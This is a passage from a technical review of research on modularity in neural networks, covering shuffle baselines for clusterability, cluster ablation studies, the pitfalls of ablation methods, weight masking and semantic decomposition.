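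The 2020 version reports every network separately and covers only plain layered networks, ten for each combination of dataset and training method, all pruned by 90%. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the CIFAR-10 photographs were shrunk and converted to greyscale to fit the same input layer. The last two columns give the n-cut divided by 4, which is the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of the cluster.

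| Training images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 copies | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 46.0% | 51.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43.2% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 46.0% | 49.9% |

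Before pruning, all ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies, and after pruning, five still were. Poor accuracy does not explain this result. These networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, but the CIFAR-10 networks with dropout were no more accurate, and nine of them passed.

The researchers had expected dropout to blur the clusters by making each neuron spread its weight over many inputs. Lange and colleagues suspected redundancy in their similarity graphs, and redundancy could explain this result too. When a group of nearly identical neurons in one layer feeds another such group in the next, the connections form a dense block of edges. Such a block might only be a backup for other neurons, with no subtask of its own.

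### Reliable differences can be small

An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 clusters means that about 70% of the edge weight in an average cluster leads out of it, compared with 77% for the shuffled copies. Each of the five networks has a lower n-cut than all of its copies, but none comes close to splitting into separate parts. The 2020 version describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

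The gap between statistical significance and effect size is widest in the largest networks. The n-cut of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, was only 1.4% below the average of its shuffled copies, but that was about 60 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the copies' n-cuts must therefore have been about 0.02% of their average. In a graph this large, almost any regularity in the trained weights will be statistically significant.

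Large networks also tend to have lower n-cuts than small ones, but most of the difference probably comes from depth, so it disappears when each network is compared with shuffled copies of itself, which are just as deep.

Shuffled copies also reproduce much of the effect of pruning. In the 2020 experiments, pruning lowered the average n-cut of MNIST networks trained without dropout from 2.44 to 2.00. Shuffled copies of the pruned networks averaged 2.04, so sparsity and the distribution of weights account for about nine tenths of the drop. The remaining tenth depends on which neurons the weights connect.

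### The number of clusters changes the answer

The 2020 version repeated the test with 2, 7 and 10 clusters. The table shows how many networks out of ten scored better than all their shuffled copies.

| Training images | Dropout | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=7$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
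| CIFAR-10 | No | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network passed, while the CIFAR-10 networks without dropout went from almost always failing to almost always passing. The researchers conjectured that their main results hold as long as the number of clusters is not too small.

Depth offers a likely explanation for the failures at $k=2$. Suppose that all the weights in a network of this shape were equal. Putting the inputs and the first hidden layer in one cluster and everything else in the other cuts 65,536 of the 399,872 edges, and the n-cut is

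$$\frac{65{,}536}{466{,}944}+\frac{65{,}536}{332{,}800}=0.337$$

The trained MNIST networks had an average modularity score of 0.333, and their shuffled copies averaged 0.330. If the algorithm was dividing the networks between early and late layers, the copies should score about the same, because shuffling within layers has little effect on that division.

Before training, a network's n-cut is about what its layers alone would produce. If we divide each of the two halves further, giving every part an equal share of each layer, the same calculation gives an n-cut of $k-1.663$ for $k$ clusters, however we divide them. For four clusters that is 2.34, and 200 networks with random starting weights all scored between 2.30 and 2.45.

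Larger values of $k$ force the algorithm to divide neurons within layers, where functions computed in parallel would show up. But some boundaries may still separate early layers from late ones, so a cluster in a network that passes at $k=12$ might just be a stage of processing.

### Which connections survive and how strong they are

Pruning decides which connections survive, and training sets their strengths. To separate these effects, the 2020 study also made copies in which it shuffled only the nonzero weights within each layer, keeping every surviving connection in place. The table gives average n-cuts for four clusters. A lower n-cut means clearer clusters.

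| Networks | Trained | Strengths shuffled | All weights shuffled | Beat all copies with shuffled strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.840 | 1.905 | 2.037 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.880 | 1.943 | 1.993 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.726 | 1.794 | 2.015 | 7 of 10 |

Shuffling the strengths raises the n-cut by 0.06 to 0.07 in every row. The rows differ mainly in the effect of the connections that survive pruning. In MNIST networks without dropout, those connections are slightly less clusterable than randomly placed ones. With dropout, they are much more clusterable, and they account for about two thirds of the network's advantage over full shuffles on MNIST and three quarters on Fashion-MNIST. Dropout therefore seems to affect clusterability mostly by changing which connections pruning removes.

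The Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout all failed this version of the test, even though their average advantage was as large as in the other rows. They failed because their copies' scores varied so much, with standard deviations of up to 0.15, compared with about 0.02 for full shuffles of the same networks. Each network scored lower than most of its 320 copies, but between 10 and 80 copies scored lower still. The clustering algorithm may cause some of this variation, since it can return a poor partition for one copy and a good one for the next. The copies share any groups that pruning created, so this failure does not rule such groups out.

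### What shuffling does to individual neurons

Neither kind of shuffle preserves a neuron's total incoming or outgoing weight, and evening out these totals can change the n-cut in either direction.

Suppose two layers have 256 neurons each, but only 16 neurons in each layer have any connections. Each of the 16 in the first layer connects to all 16 in the second with a weight of 1. These 256 edges form a single dense block, and no partition into 12 clusters can have an n-cut below 11. A shuffled copy scatters the same edges over all 512 neurons, so the average neuron has only one. The shuffled graph has dozens of separate pieces, which can be grouped into 12 clusters with no edges between them, for an n-cut of 0. Something like this may explain the results for the MNIST networks with L1 regularisation. The penalty drives many weights to nearly zero, and if the remaining strong ones are concentrated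 on a few neurons, shuffling will produce copies with much lower n-cuts.

Filan and colleagues retrained networks whose n-cut was near zero. A graph with such a score is almost disconnected, which can happen when too few strong connections remain to link its parts. Replacing these networks makes sense if the aim is to study ordinary ones, but readers can then learn little from the published averages about how often training produces nearly disconnected networks.

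Unequal neurons can also make a network pass. Suppose that an input layer, a hidden ReLU layer and an output layer all have the same width, and that every weight is 1. The hidden neurons are interchangeable, and shuffling changes nothing. Now rescale half of the hidden neurons so that their incoming weights are 3 and their outgoing weights 1/3, and do the reverse to the other half. The network still computes the same function. But if we group the first half with the inputs and the second half with the outputs, the n-cut is

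$$\frac{2}{3^2+1}=0.2$$

In a shuffled copy, the hidden neurons all have about the same total weight in and out, and if the layers are wide, the lowest n-cut is close to 1. The rescaled network would have a much lower n-cut than its copies, although its two clusters don't correspond to separate subtasks. Real training is unlikely to produce such a neat arrangement, but milder differences between neurons could contribute to the small advantages that Filan and colleagues measured.

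One remedy is to make random copies that keep each neuron's total weight. *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* (2025) found that significance measured against a null model of this kind depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight in a graph by a factor $A$ leaves the graph's own modularity score unchanged, but in the random copies both the average maximum score and its standard deviation shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt A$ once $A$ is large. Making all the weights 100 times as large would therefore cut the standard deviation to about a tenth and make the result look far more significant. Trade figures have this problem when someone switches from dollars to cents, and a neural network's weights have no natural unit. The per-layer shuffle avoids the problem because multiplying all the network's weights by a factor multiplies the copies' weights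 by the same factor.

### Tasks with separable parts

If clusters reflect subtasks, networks trained on tasks with separate parts should have clearer clusters. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which every input contained two small pictures side by side. Some networks were trained on pairs of different things, which they could process in parallel, and the controls were trained on pairs of the same thing. As predicted, networks trained on different things had clearer clusters relative to their shuffled copies than the controls did, but their n-cuts were no lower. In a second version, the two pictures occupied separate colour channels of one image. Convolutional networks trained on different pictures had somewhat clearer clusters than the controls, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies.

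This moderately supports the idea, but newer work suggests that a divisible task may not be enough by itself. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), the task consisted of four independent functions, and the connections became modular when training included a penalty motivated by noise in real neurons.

The 2020 study instead mixed whole datasets in pairs, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset called LINES, in which the network counts white vertical lines on a black background. In some mixtures, every class contained images from both datasets. In others, classes 0 to 4 came from one dataset and classes 5 to 9 from the second. If different regions of a network handle different kinds of image, a network trained on a mixture should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone.

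Mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10 behaved as predicted. Without dropout, networks trained on only one of the two datasets averaged 2.00 and 2.06, while those trained on mixtures averaged 1.82 with shared classes and 1.59 with separate ones. But seven of the eight results for mixtures that included LINES fell between the scores for the two source datasets. The researchers drew no conclusion. They thought the mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10 might be more informative about natural images because LINES is so artificial.

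The comparison was also weaker than the one for halves because it used absolute n-cuts and no shuffled copies. Absolute n-cuts can be a poor guide to what a network has learned. For example, networks trained on LINES with dropout had the lowest average n-cut for any dataset, 1.14, but counted the lines correctly in only 31% of test images.

In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) later described this work's experiments on datasets as having "ambiguous results that are not predicted by any simple theory".

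### Networks that memorised noise

The most revealing experiments used images with random pixels and random labels. The labels follow no pattern, so a network can only get the training labels right by memorising them.

When trained on 60,000 of these images, the networks stayed at about 10% accuracy, the rate for guessing. Networks without dropout memorised every label when they were trained for longer on 3,000 images in a fixed order. The table gives n-cuts after pruning, again for four clusters, with Fashion-MNIST for comparison.

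| Training data, no dropout | Training accuracy | Beat all 320 copies | Trained | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 noise images | 10% | 0 of 10 | 2.093 | 2.081 |
| 60,000 noise images, 1,000 passes before pruning | 10% | 1 of 10 | 2.082 | 2.082 |
| 3,000 noise images | 100% | 10 of 10 | 1.880 | 2.008 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98% | 10 of 10 | 1.880 | 1.992 |

The first two rows show that adjusting weights thousands of times does not create clusters if the network learns nothing. However, three of the ten networks trained with dropout for 1,000 epochs did pass, so the researchers called that experiment somewhat ambiguous. Once the networks could fit their data, all ten passed, with the same average n-cut as networks that had learned to recognise clothing. They beat their shuffled copies by three times as much as the MNIST networks without dropout did, and only seven of those MNIST networks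 passed.

When the researchers added dropout to the experiment with 3,000 images, the networks failed to memorise the labels, and only three of ten passed. Dropout made networks more clusterable on every real dataset, so the low pass rate is good evidence that fitting the data matters and that the small dataset and long training are not enough.

A high score is evidence of separate subtasks only if it is less common in networks that have none. Random labels have no subtasks that a person could name, such as detecting sleeves or counting strokes, yet the networks that memorised them beat their shuffled copies every time. Beating the shuffled copies therefore seems to indicate that a pruned network has fitted its training data, whatever the data were. It gives little reason to think that the network divided the problem into meaningful parts.

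The memorising networks may still have divided their work, with each cluster storing the labels of different images. That would be a kind of functional decomposition, and ablating the clusters one at a time could reveal it. The 2020 study reports ablations for a Fashion-MNIST network but not for the memorising networks. Even if they did divide their work this way, the modularity score would not show whether such clusters in an unfamiliar network did something as general as detecting an edge or as arbitrary as storing 250 labels.

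Scores from before pruning do not reliably separate the two cases either. The memorising networks then had an average n-cut of 2.46, no better than random starting weights, compared with 2.18 for the Fashion-MNIST networks. But MNIST networks without dropout averaged 2.44 before pruning, almost the same as the memorising networks, even though they recognised 98% of new digits after it. The researchers warned that their work gave "almost no understanding" of what the clusters do.

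### Repeating the test on newer networks

No one appears to have repeated the shuffle test on a transformer's weights, and the closest follow-ups use a different graph or address a different question. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, found pretrained models to be "highly unclusterable" and then trained networks to form separate clusters. Their finding need not contradict Filan and colleagues, because a network that sends 70% of its edge weight out of its clusters is hard to divide even if its shuffled copies are harder to divide. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* adapts the earlier clustering method to split a single layer of a trained network, which avoids clusters based on depth but doesn't test the whole weight graph.

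Li, Han and colleagues' *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) comes closer to a weight graph for language models. The nodes are attention heads, and the strength of an edge is the size of the matrix product that links what one head writes to the residual stream with what a later head reads from it. To find clusters, however, they ran Louvain on correlations between the heads' activity instead of on this graph. They compared GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with a version with random weights.

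They also define a null model for the weight graph, in which they permute the heads within each layer and recompute the edges. This can be used to test whether heads known to belong together have similar connections. It could not serve as a shuffle baseline for modularity, because permuting whole heads only relabels the nodes, so every copy would have the same maximum Q as the original. A usable baseline would have to break up the heads, for instance by randomly re-pairing their read and write matrices within each layer.

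Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Li and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on one graphics processor to compute the connections, find the clusters in the activity graph and run their statistical tests for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights.

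## Ablating the clusters that the graph reveals

A network can score as more modular than its shuffled copies even if its clusters have no distinct functions, so finding out what a cluster does requires ablating it. Hod and colleagues did this for image classifiers ranging from small MNIST networks to VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. Ablating some clusters hurt performance much more than ablating random groups of neurons, but the damage was rarely concentrated in particular classes of image.

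### Clusters and their random counterparts

Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide each small or medium-sized network into 16 clusters and each ImageNet network into 32. They built the graph from either weights or activation correlations, and they clustered either the whole network at once or each layer together with its neighbours. This gave four partitions of every network.

A cluster from the whole network usually spans several layers. Hod and colleagues cut each one into single-layer pieces and ablated one piece at a time, by setting the weights into and out of its neurons to zero. For comparison, they ablated 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They skipped pieces that consisted of a single neuron or an entire layer. Comparing within layers prevents a cluster from looking special just because it is an early or late stage of processing, but the results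 apply only to slices of clusters.

The random groups match the clusters in size and layer but not in the strength of their connections. If spectral clustering tends to put strongly connected neurons together, ablating a cluster may do more damage for that reason alone.

Hod and colleagues define a group's importance as the overall drop in accuracy when it is ablated. They also compute the drop for each class of image separately and subtract the smallest from the largest to get a range. They treat a wide range as a sign of coherence, meaning that the neurons work together on something in particular. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. If ablating a group lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on every class, the group has an importance of 5 and a range of 0. If ablating it lowers accuracy by 50 points on cats and has no effect on the other classes, its importance is also 5, but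 its range is 50.

### Two summaries that can disagree

Each network has many cluster pieces, so Hod and colleagues summarise the comparisons in two ways. The Fisher statistic uses only ranks. Each piece and its 19 random groups make 20 places. First place, for the most damage, gets $p=0.025$, the next gets 0.075, and so on down to 0.975. For $n$ pieces the statistic is

$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

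If the clusters were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and $F$ would average 0.98. If every cluster ranked first, $F$ would be 3.69. The logarithm weights top ranks heavily, so a minority of unusually important clusters can raise $F$ well above chance.

The effect measure uses the amount of damage:

$$E=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2x_i}{x_i+\mu_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the damage from ablating piece $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the average damage from its random groups. It runs from 0 to 2, and Hod and colleagues take 1 to mean no difference from random groups.

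Suppose that ablating a random group lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Of ten cluster pieces, three lower it by 6 points each and rank first against random groups, while the other seven lower it by half a point each and rank sixteenth. Then $F$ is above chance at 1.29, but $E$ is below chance at 0.73. Both results are valid, because a few pieces matter a great deal and most matter little.

An effect measure below 1 is harder to interpret than one above it. Damage above the average for random groups raises the score less than an equal shortfall lowers it, so even random groups can average less than 1. If ablating half of the random groups does no damage and ablating the other half does 4 points of damage, the average is 2 points, and the expected score of another random group is (0 + 8/6)/2 = 0.67. A low value may therefore reflect only how much the damage varies from group to group.

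### Important clusters, but few class-specific ones

The table gives results for clusters found by spectral clustering on the weights of the whole network. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the Fisher statistics are averages over five trained copies.

| Network | Importance, $F$ | Importance, $E$ | Class range, $F$ | Class range, $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
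| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

All five Fisher statistics for importance are significantly above chance, as are 19 of the 20 across all four kinds of partition. The evidence is strongest for VGG-16, where an effect of 1.21 corresponds to about one and a half times the damage of an average random group. But only 5 of the 20 effect measures are clearly above 1, so in most cases there is evidence that some clusters are unusually important, but not that the typical cluster is important.

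Class-specific damage is much rarer. Only 2 of the 20 Fisher statistics for the class range are significantly above chance, and all 20 effect measures are below 1. In VGG-16 the Fisher statistic is 0.49, well below the 0.98 expected by chance. Ablating its clusters does more overall damage than ablating random groups, but spreads the damage more evenly over the classes.

Both exceptions come from weight clusters in the CIFAR-10 VGG networks. The whole-network exception is weak evidence for class-specific clusters. Its Fisher statistic is 2.12, but its effect is only 0.41. A piece that beats all 19 random groups must score at least 1 on the effect measure, so at most about 40% of the pieces can have come first. The rest must often have ranked high while falling well below the random average. That can happen if a few random groups do enormous damage, or if many groups do none and tie. The exception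 also nearly disappears in VGG networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights, where the Fisher statistic is 1.13 and the effect is 0.995.

Classes may be the wrong subtasks to look for. A group of neurons that detects fur helps to recognise cats, dogs and deer, so losing it would lower accuracy on several classes. Hod and colleagues also tested coherence with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to activate a chosen group of neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate the whole group, the neurons probably respond to related features. By this measure, 15 of 20 Fisher statistics were significantly above chance, including all those for VGG-16 and the similar VGG-19. But when they checked whether the network assigned these images confidently to one class, the results were mostly no better than chance.

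They also trained networks to add two digits shown side by side in one image and output only the last digit of the sum. Nearly all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, unlike random groups of neurons. Reading each digit is a real subtask, but this evidence comes from correlations between neurons and pixels. Ablating a cluster and checking which digit the network could no longer read would have been a better test.

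Feature visualisation does not show what the network would lose without a group either. A group of near-copies of a single neuron would score very well on it. Hod and colleagues considered whether redundancy explained their results and gave two reasons for doubting it. Clustering by activation correlations should group redundant neurons more easily than clustering by weights, yet the resulting clusters were not reliably more important or coherent. The CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or the weight penalty, which should contain less redundancy, also had important clusters. The second reason has less support than it seems, because the visualisation results printed for these networks match the ablation results almost digit for digit. This looks like a copying error, so only the ablation results are usable for these networks.

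The study finds that some clusters matter to performance in nearly every network, which supports the weakest of the three functional claims. It gives little support to the claim that a cluster matters to one subtask and not to others, at least when the subtasks are classes. It does not test whether a cluster can do anything without the rest of the network. A workshop version of this research, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The term "locally specialized" is generous for clusters that are important but seldom class-specific.

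### Does a better score predict a larger effect?

Hod and colleagues compare a partition's clusters against random groups. This tests whether spectral clustering finds better groups than chance, but not whether networks with better scores have more separable functions, or whether a network's best-scoring partition is more functional than one that scores slightly worse.

The results only hint at a link between modularity scores and the importance of clusters. The small convolutional networks, most of which scored no better than their shuffled copies in the work of Filan and colleagues, also had the lowest importance statistics for weight clusters, and VGG-16 had the highest. But five kinds of network are too few to establish a correlation, and they differ in size, depth, data and training.

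One suitable experiment would compare many partitions of a single network. A researcher could start from the best partition and swap more and more pairs of same-layer neurons between clusters, which lowers the score without changing the clusters' sizes. If the score reflects how functions are divided among clusters, the effects of ablating a cluster should become less specific as the score falls. This design keeps the network fixed, including its accuracy and the scale of its weights.

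A second experiment would compare perhaps a hundred networks with the same architecture, data and accuracy, trained from different random starts. For each network, the researcher would normalise the neurons, measure how far the modularity score exceeds that of shuffled copies, and look for double dissociations between subtasks chosen in advance. Mixing training methods would complicate the comparison. Dropout, for example, makes networks more clusterable and may also make them more redundant, which changes how much damage an ablation does.

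### What ablation can hide or exaggerate

If two clusters perform the same function, the network can lose either one without harm, so ablating them one at a time can make both look useless. Ablating clusters in pairs would expose this redundancy, because removing both would do much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Sixteen clusters make only 120 pairs, so the test is practical.

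Other parts can also become more influential after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate one attention layer in a language model, another compensates by increasing its effect. The measured damage then reflects how the network behaves without the ablated part, which may differ from what that part contributes in the intact network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda that attributes this compensation partly to LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations. If a large contribution disappears, the rescaling can amplify what remains.

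Ablation can exaggerate importance as well. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 10 on every input and that a bias of −10 in the next layer cancels it. The neuron carries no information, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer by 10 every time and may ruin the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zero is an arbitrary value and can push a model far outside its usual range of activations. It prefers two other methods:

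- Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from a different input.

Both remove information that varies between inputs while keeping whatever stays constant. In the example, they would correctly leave the output alone.

Mean ablation can, however, do more damage than zero ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly more damage in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, probably because many ReLU neurons output zero for most images. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the others, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that harms performance least, so that less of the measured damage comes from a poor choice of constant. *Every Ablation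 Is a Dose* treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention.

Hod and colleagues used zero ablation. Since their random groups do not match the clusters in average activation, part of the extra damage from ablating some clusters could come from larger shifts in the next layer. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the damage this explains.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

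Even a clean ablation can suggest the wrong function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

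Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each affected some games but not others when removed, and some were needed by only one game. The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, and a game fails if it happens to depend on the missing operation, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not dedicated to Donkey Kong.

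A double dissociation would not prevent this mistake. If losing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and losing another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a perfect double dissociation, even though neither transistor's function is specific to a game. The result shows that the games depend on different parts, but the names of the games are bad descriptions of what those parts do. Describing clusters by the image classes that ablating them affects could be misleading in the same way.

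Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for instance by making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. They also accept that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they would not call the result an understanding of the system. Clusters are larger than single neurons, but this helps only if the partition's boundaries are in the right places.

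### Controls for importance and for specificity

Comparing a part with matched random groups shows whether it matters more than its size would suggest. To learn whether it matters to one task in particular, a researcher also has to ablate parts found for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) makes both comparisons in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions.

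For each task, they used attribution methods, rather than graph clustering, to find the attention heads and MLP blocks (a transformer's layers of ordinary neurons) that mattered most across 1,000 examples. On most tasks, ablating the task's own set did more harm than ablating random sets with the same number of heads and blocks. But with the main attribution method, it reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating sets found for other tasks. The sets for different tasks shared many MLP blocks, so they were important but not specific, like most of the clusters in VGG-16.

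Sets of individual neurons were far more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. A set can therefore be specific to a task and still leave out most of what the network uses on any one input. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, so setting activations to zero does not explain them.

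### Searching for the function directly

Csordás and colleagues look for sets of weights instead of clusters because, they argue, neurons can be mere wires, shared by several functions whose weights are separate. Their method learns a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed:

1. Freeze the trained weights and give each one a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
2. Draw several random masks for each batch of examples, run the masked network on the chosen subtask, and adjust the probabilities to reduce the error. A penalty lowers the probability of any weight that the subtask does not need.
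3. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half.

Applying the mask tests sufficiency, and inverting it gives an ablation test.

In the experiment with two additions described earlier, Csordás and colleagues found a double dissociation. When one network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations, the separation was much worse:

| Weights left in place | Addition | Multiplication |
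|---|---|---|
| Only the set for addition | 100% | 0% |
| All but the set for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Only the set for multiplication | 1% | 100% |
| All but the set for multiplication | 20% | 17% |

The weights for addition and the weights for multiplication could each perform their operation alone, but removing the multiplication weights also destroyed addition. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations shared many weights, especially near the inputs and outputs. Testing only whether each set of weights was sufficient would have made the operations look separate.

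Csordás and colleagues used masks to find class-specific parts in image classifiers, where Hod and colleagues mostly did not find any. They trained the masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, so that the masks would drop any weights needed only for that class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by nearly 100% in the 110-layer ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. These networks differ from those of Hod and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that class-specific weights can run through neurons that many classes share, in which case no partition of whole neurons could isolate those weights.

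The size of these drops may overstate how separate the classes are. If the data used to train the mask contains no aeroplanes, any tendency to answer "aeroplane" counts as an error. Training therefore rewards removing weights that support that answer, as well as weights that have become unnecessary.

A more general objection is that a mask might create a function instead of finding one. Earlier research had shown that masks can get useful performance out of networks with random weights. Csordás and colleagues tested this by masking only the early or only the late layers. If the mask had changed how the network worked, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the rest, but accuracy usually fell only slightly. They also built a network in which two additions had to share their hidden layers, and the masks correctly showed almost complete sharing. Relearning the mask from a different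 random start kept nearly the same weights, with an average overlap of 93%.

The large network for the double addition was an exception to the half-masking test, apparently because it contained several subnetworks that could each do the job. When Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden-layer weights that the mask had chosen for one sum, leaving the input and output layers intact, the network still did both sums with about 90% accuracy. The sums were separable, but the masks had missed some of the weights that could compute each one, so the clean double dissociation depended on also removing connections at the inputs and outputs.

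### Preserving behaviour, not just accuracy

All these tests measure accuracy, which can stay the same while a network's answers change. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of inputs if their mistakes fall on different inputs. If removing a cluster makes 5% of the answers wrong and corrects another 5%, the cluster has an importance of zero.

Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish structural decomposition, which divides a network by its architecture or connections, from semantic decomposition, which also preserves its behaviour. They build one smaller component for each class and combine the components' scores to choose an answer. The decomposition has to meet three conditions:

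- The combined components give a different answer from the original network on at most 10% of borderline inputs.
- No two components share more than half of the units that they use between them.
- Every component is at least 30% smaller than the original.

Borderline inputs are the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the original network's top two scores. Small changes to the network are most likely to alter its answer on these inputs.

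The table shows results for BERT, a language model that Lee and colleagues used to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes (DBPedia) and news stories into 4 (AG News). Wanda is a standard pruning method that ranks weights by their size and by the activations they multiply.

| Data | How the components were made | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | Learned masks over neurons | 0.052 | 0.363 | Yes |
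| AG News | Learned masks over neurons | 0.213 | 0.395 | No |
| DBPedia | Wanda, single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | No |
| DBPedia | Wanda, whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.989 | No |

Wanda preserved behaviour best when it removed single weights, but it kept almost the same weights for every class, so the 14 smaller networks it produced were nearly identical. No configuration succeeded on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Masks that preserved their answers produced components that overlapped almost completely, and separating the components changed too many answers. This overlap is compatible with the class-specific weights that Csordás and colleagues found, if each class has a few weights of its own and shares most of the rest with other classes.

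Passing the test does not prove that every component works correctly. In the successful DBPedia decomposition, the worst component disagreed with the original network on 51% of borderline inputs, and combining all 14 scores hid most of its errors. The components also correspond to classes, so the test would not detect a division into other subtasks.

Clusters from a weight graph never overlap, and most are much smaller than the network, so they would usually meet the two structural conditions. The condition on behaviour is harder to meet, partly because a cluster has no output of its own, so a researcher would have to decide how to turn its activations into an answer. A simpler improvement would be to repeat the ablations of Hod and colleagues and count how many borderline answers change, for both clusters and random groups.

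## Whether structure and function rise and fall together

Testing whether better-separated graphs have better-separated functions requires varying one and measuring the other. Béna and Goodman did this by setting the modularity scores of small networks by hand. Specialisation rose with the score, but most of the rise came when the score was almost at its maximum. Other studies found a mismatch in the opposite direction, where functions are separate although the weights, or even the neurons, do not divide in the same way.

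### Two modules and one shared bit

Béna and Goodman built recurrent networks from two modules, A and B, of 25 neurons each. All the neurons within a module connect to one another, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exist in each direction. Each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network has to output one module's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other module's digit if one is odd and the other is even.

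The task seems well suited to a division of labour, because each module can read its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

With $n$ neurons per module, there are $n^2$ connections inside each module and $pn^2$ in each direction between them. The share inside modules is therefore $1/(1+p)$, compared with the half expected by chance, so

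$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

| $p$ | Q | Connections each way, 25 neurons per module | Connections each way, 100 neurons per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 156 | 2,500 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | 69 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.0016 | 0.498 | 1 | 16 |

After training, Béna and Goodman measured how strongly each module was linked to each digit, in three ways:

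- **Probing:** freeze the network and train a new classifier to read a digit from one module's activations.
- **Ablation:** train a new classifier on the activations of both modules, then blank out one module and see how much worse the classifier reads each digit.
- **Correlation:** keep one digit the same, change the other, and see how similar the module's activations remain.

They rescale each result so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If $M_{A,a}$ is the link between module A and its own digit $a$, and so on, the specialisation of the network is

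$$F=\frac12\Big|(M_{A,a}-M_{A,b})-(M_{B,a}-M_{B,b})\Big|$$

Suppose a probe reads each module's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other module's digit 60% of the time. Since guessing is correct 10% of the time, the rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.56, and $F$ is 0.39. A module always receives its own digit, so in this design specialisation falls mainly because the module also receives information about the other digit.

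### Weak specialisation at high scores

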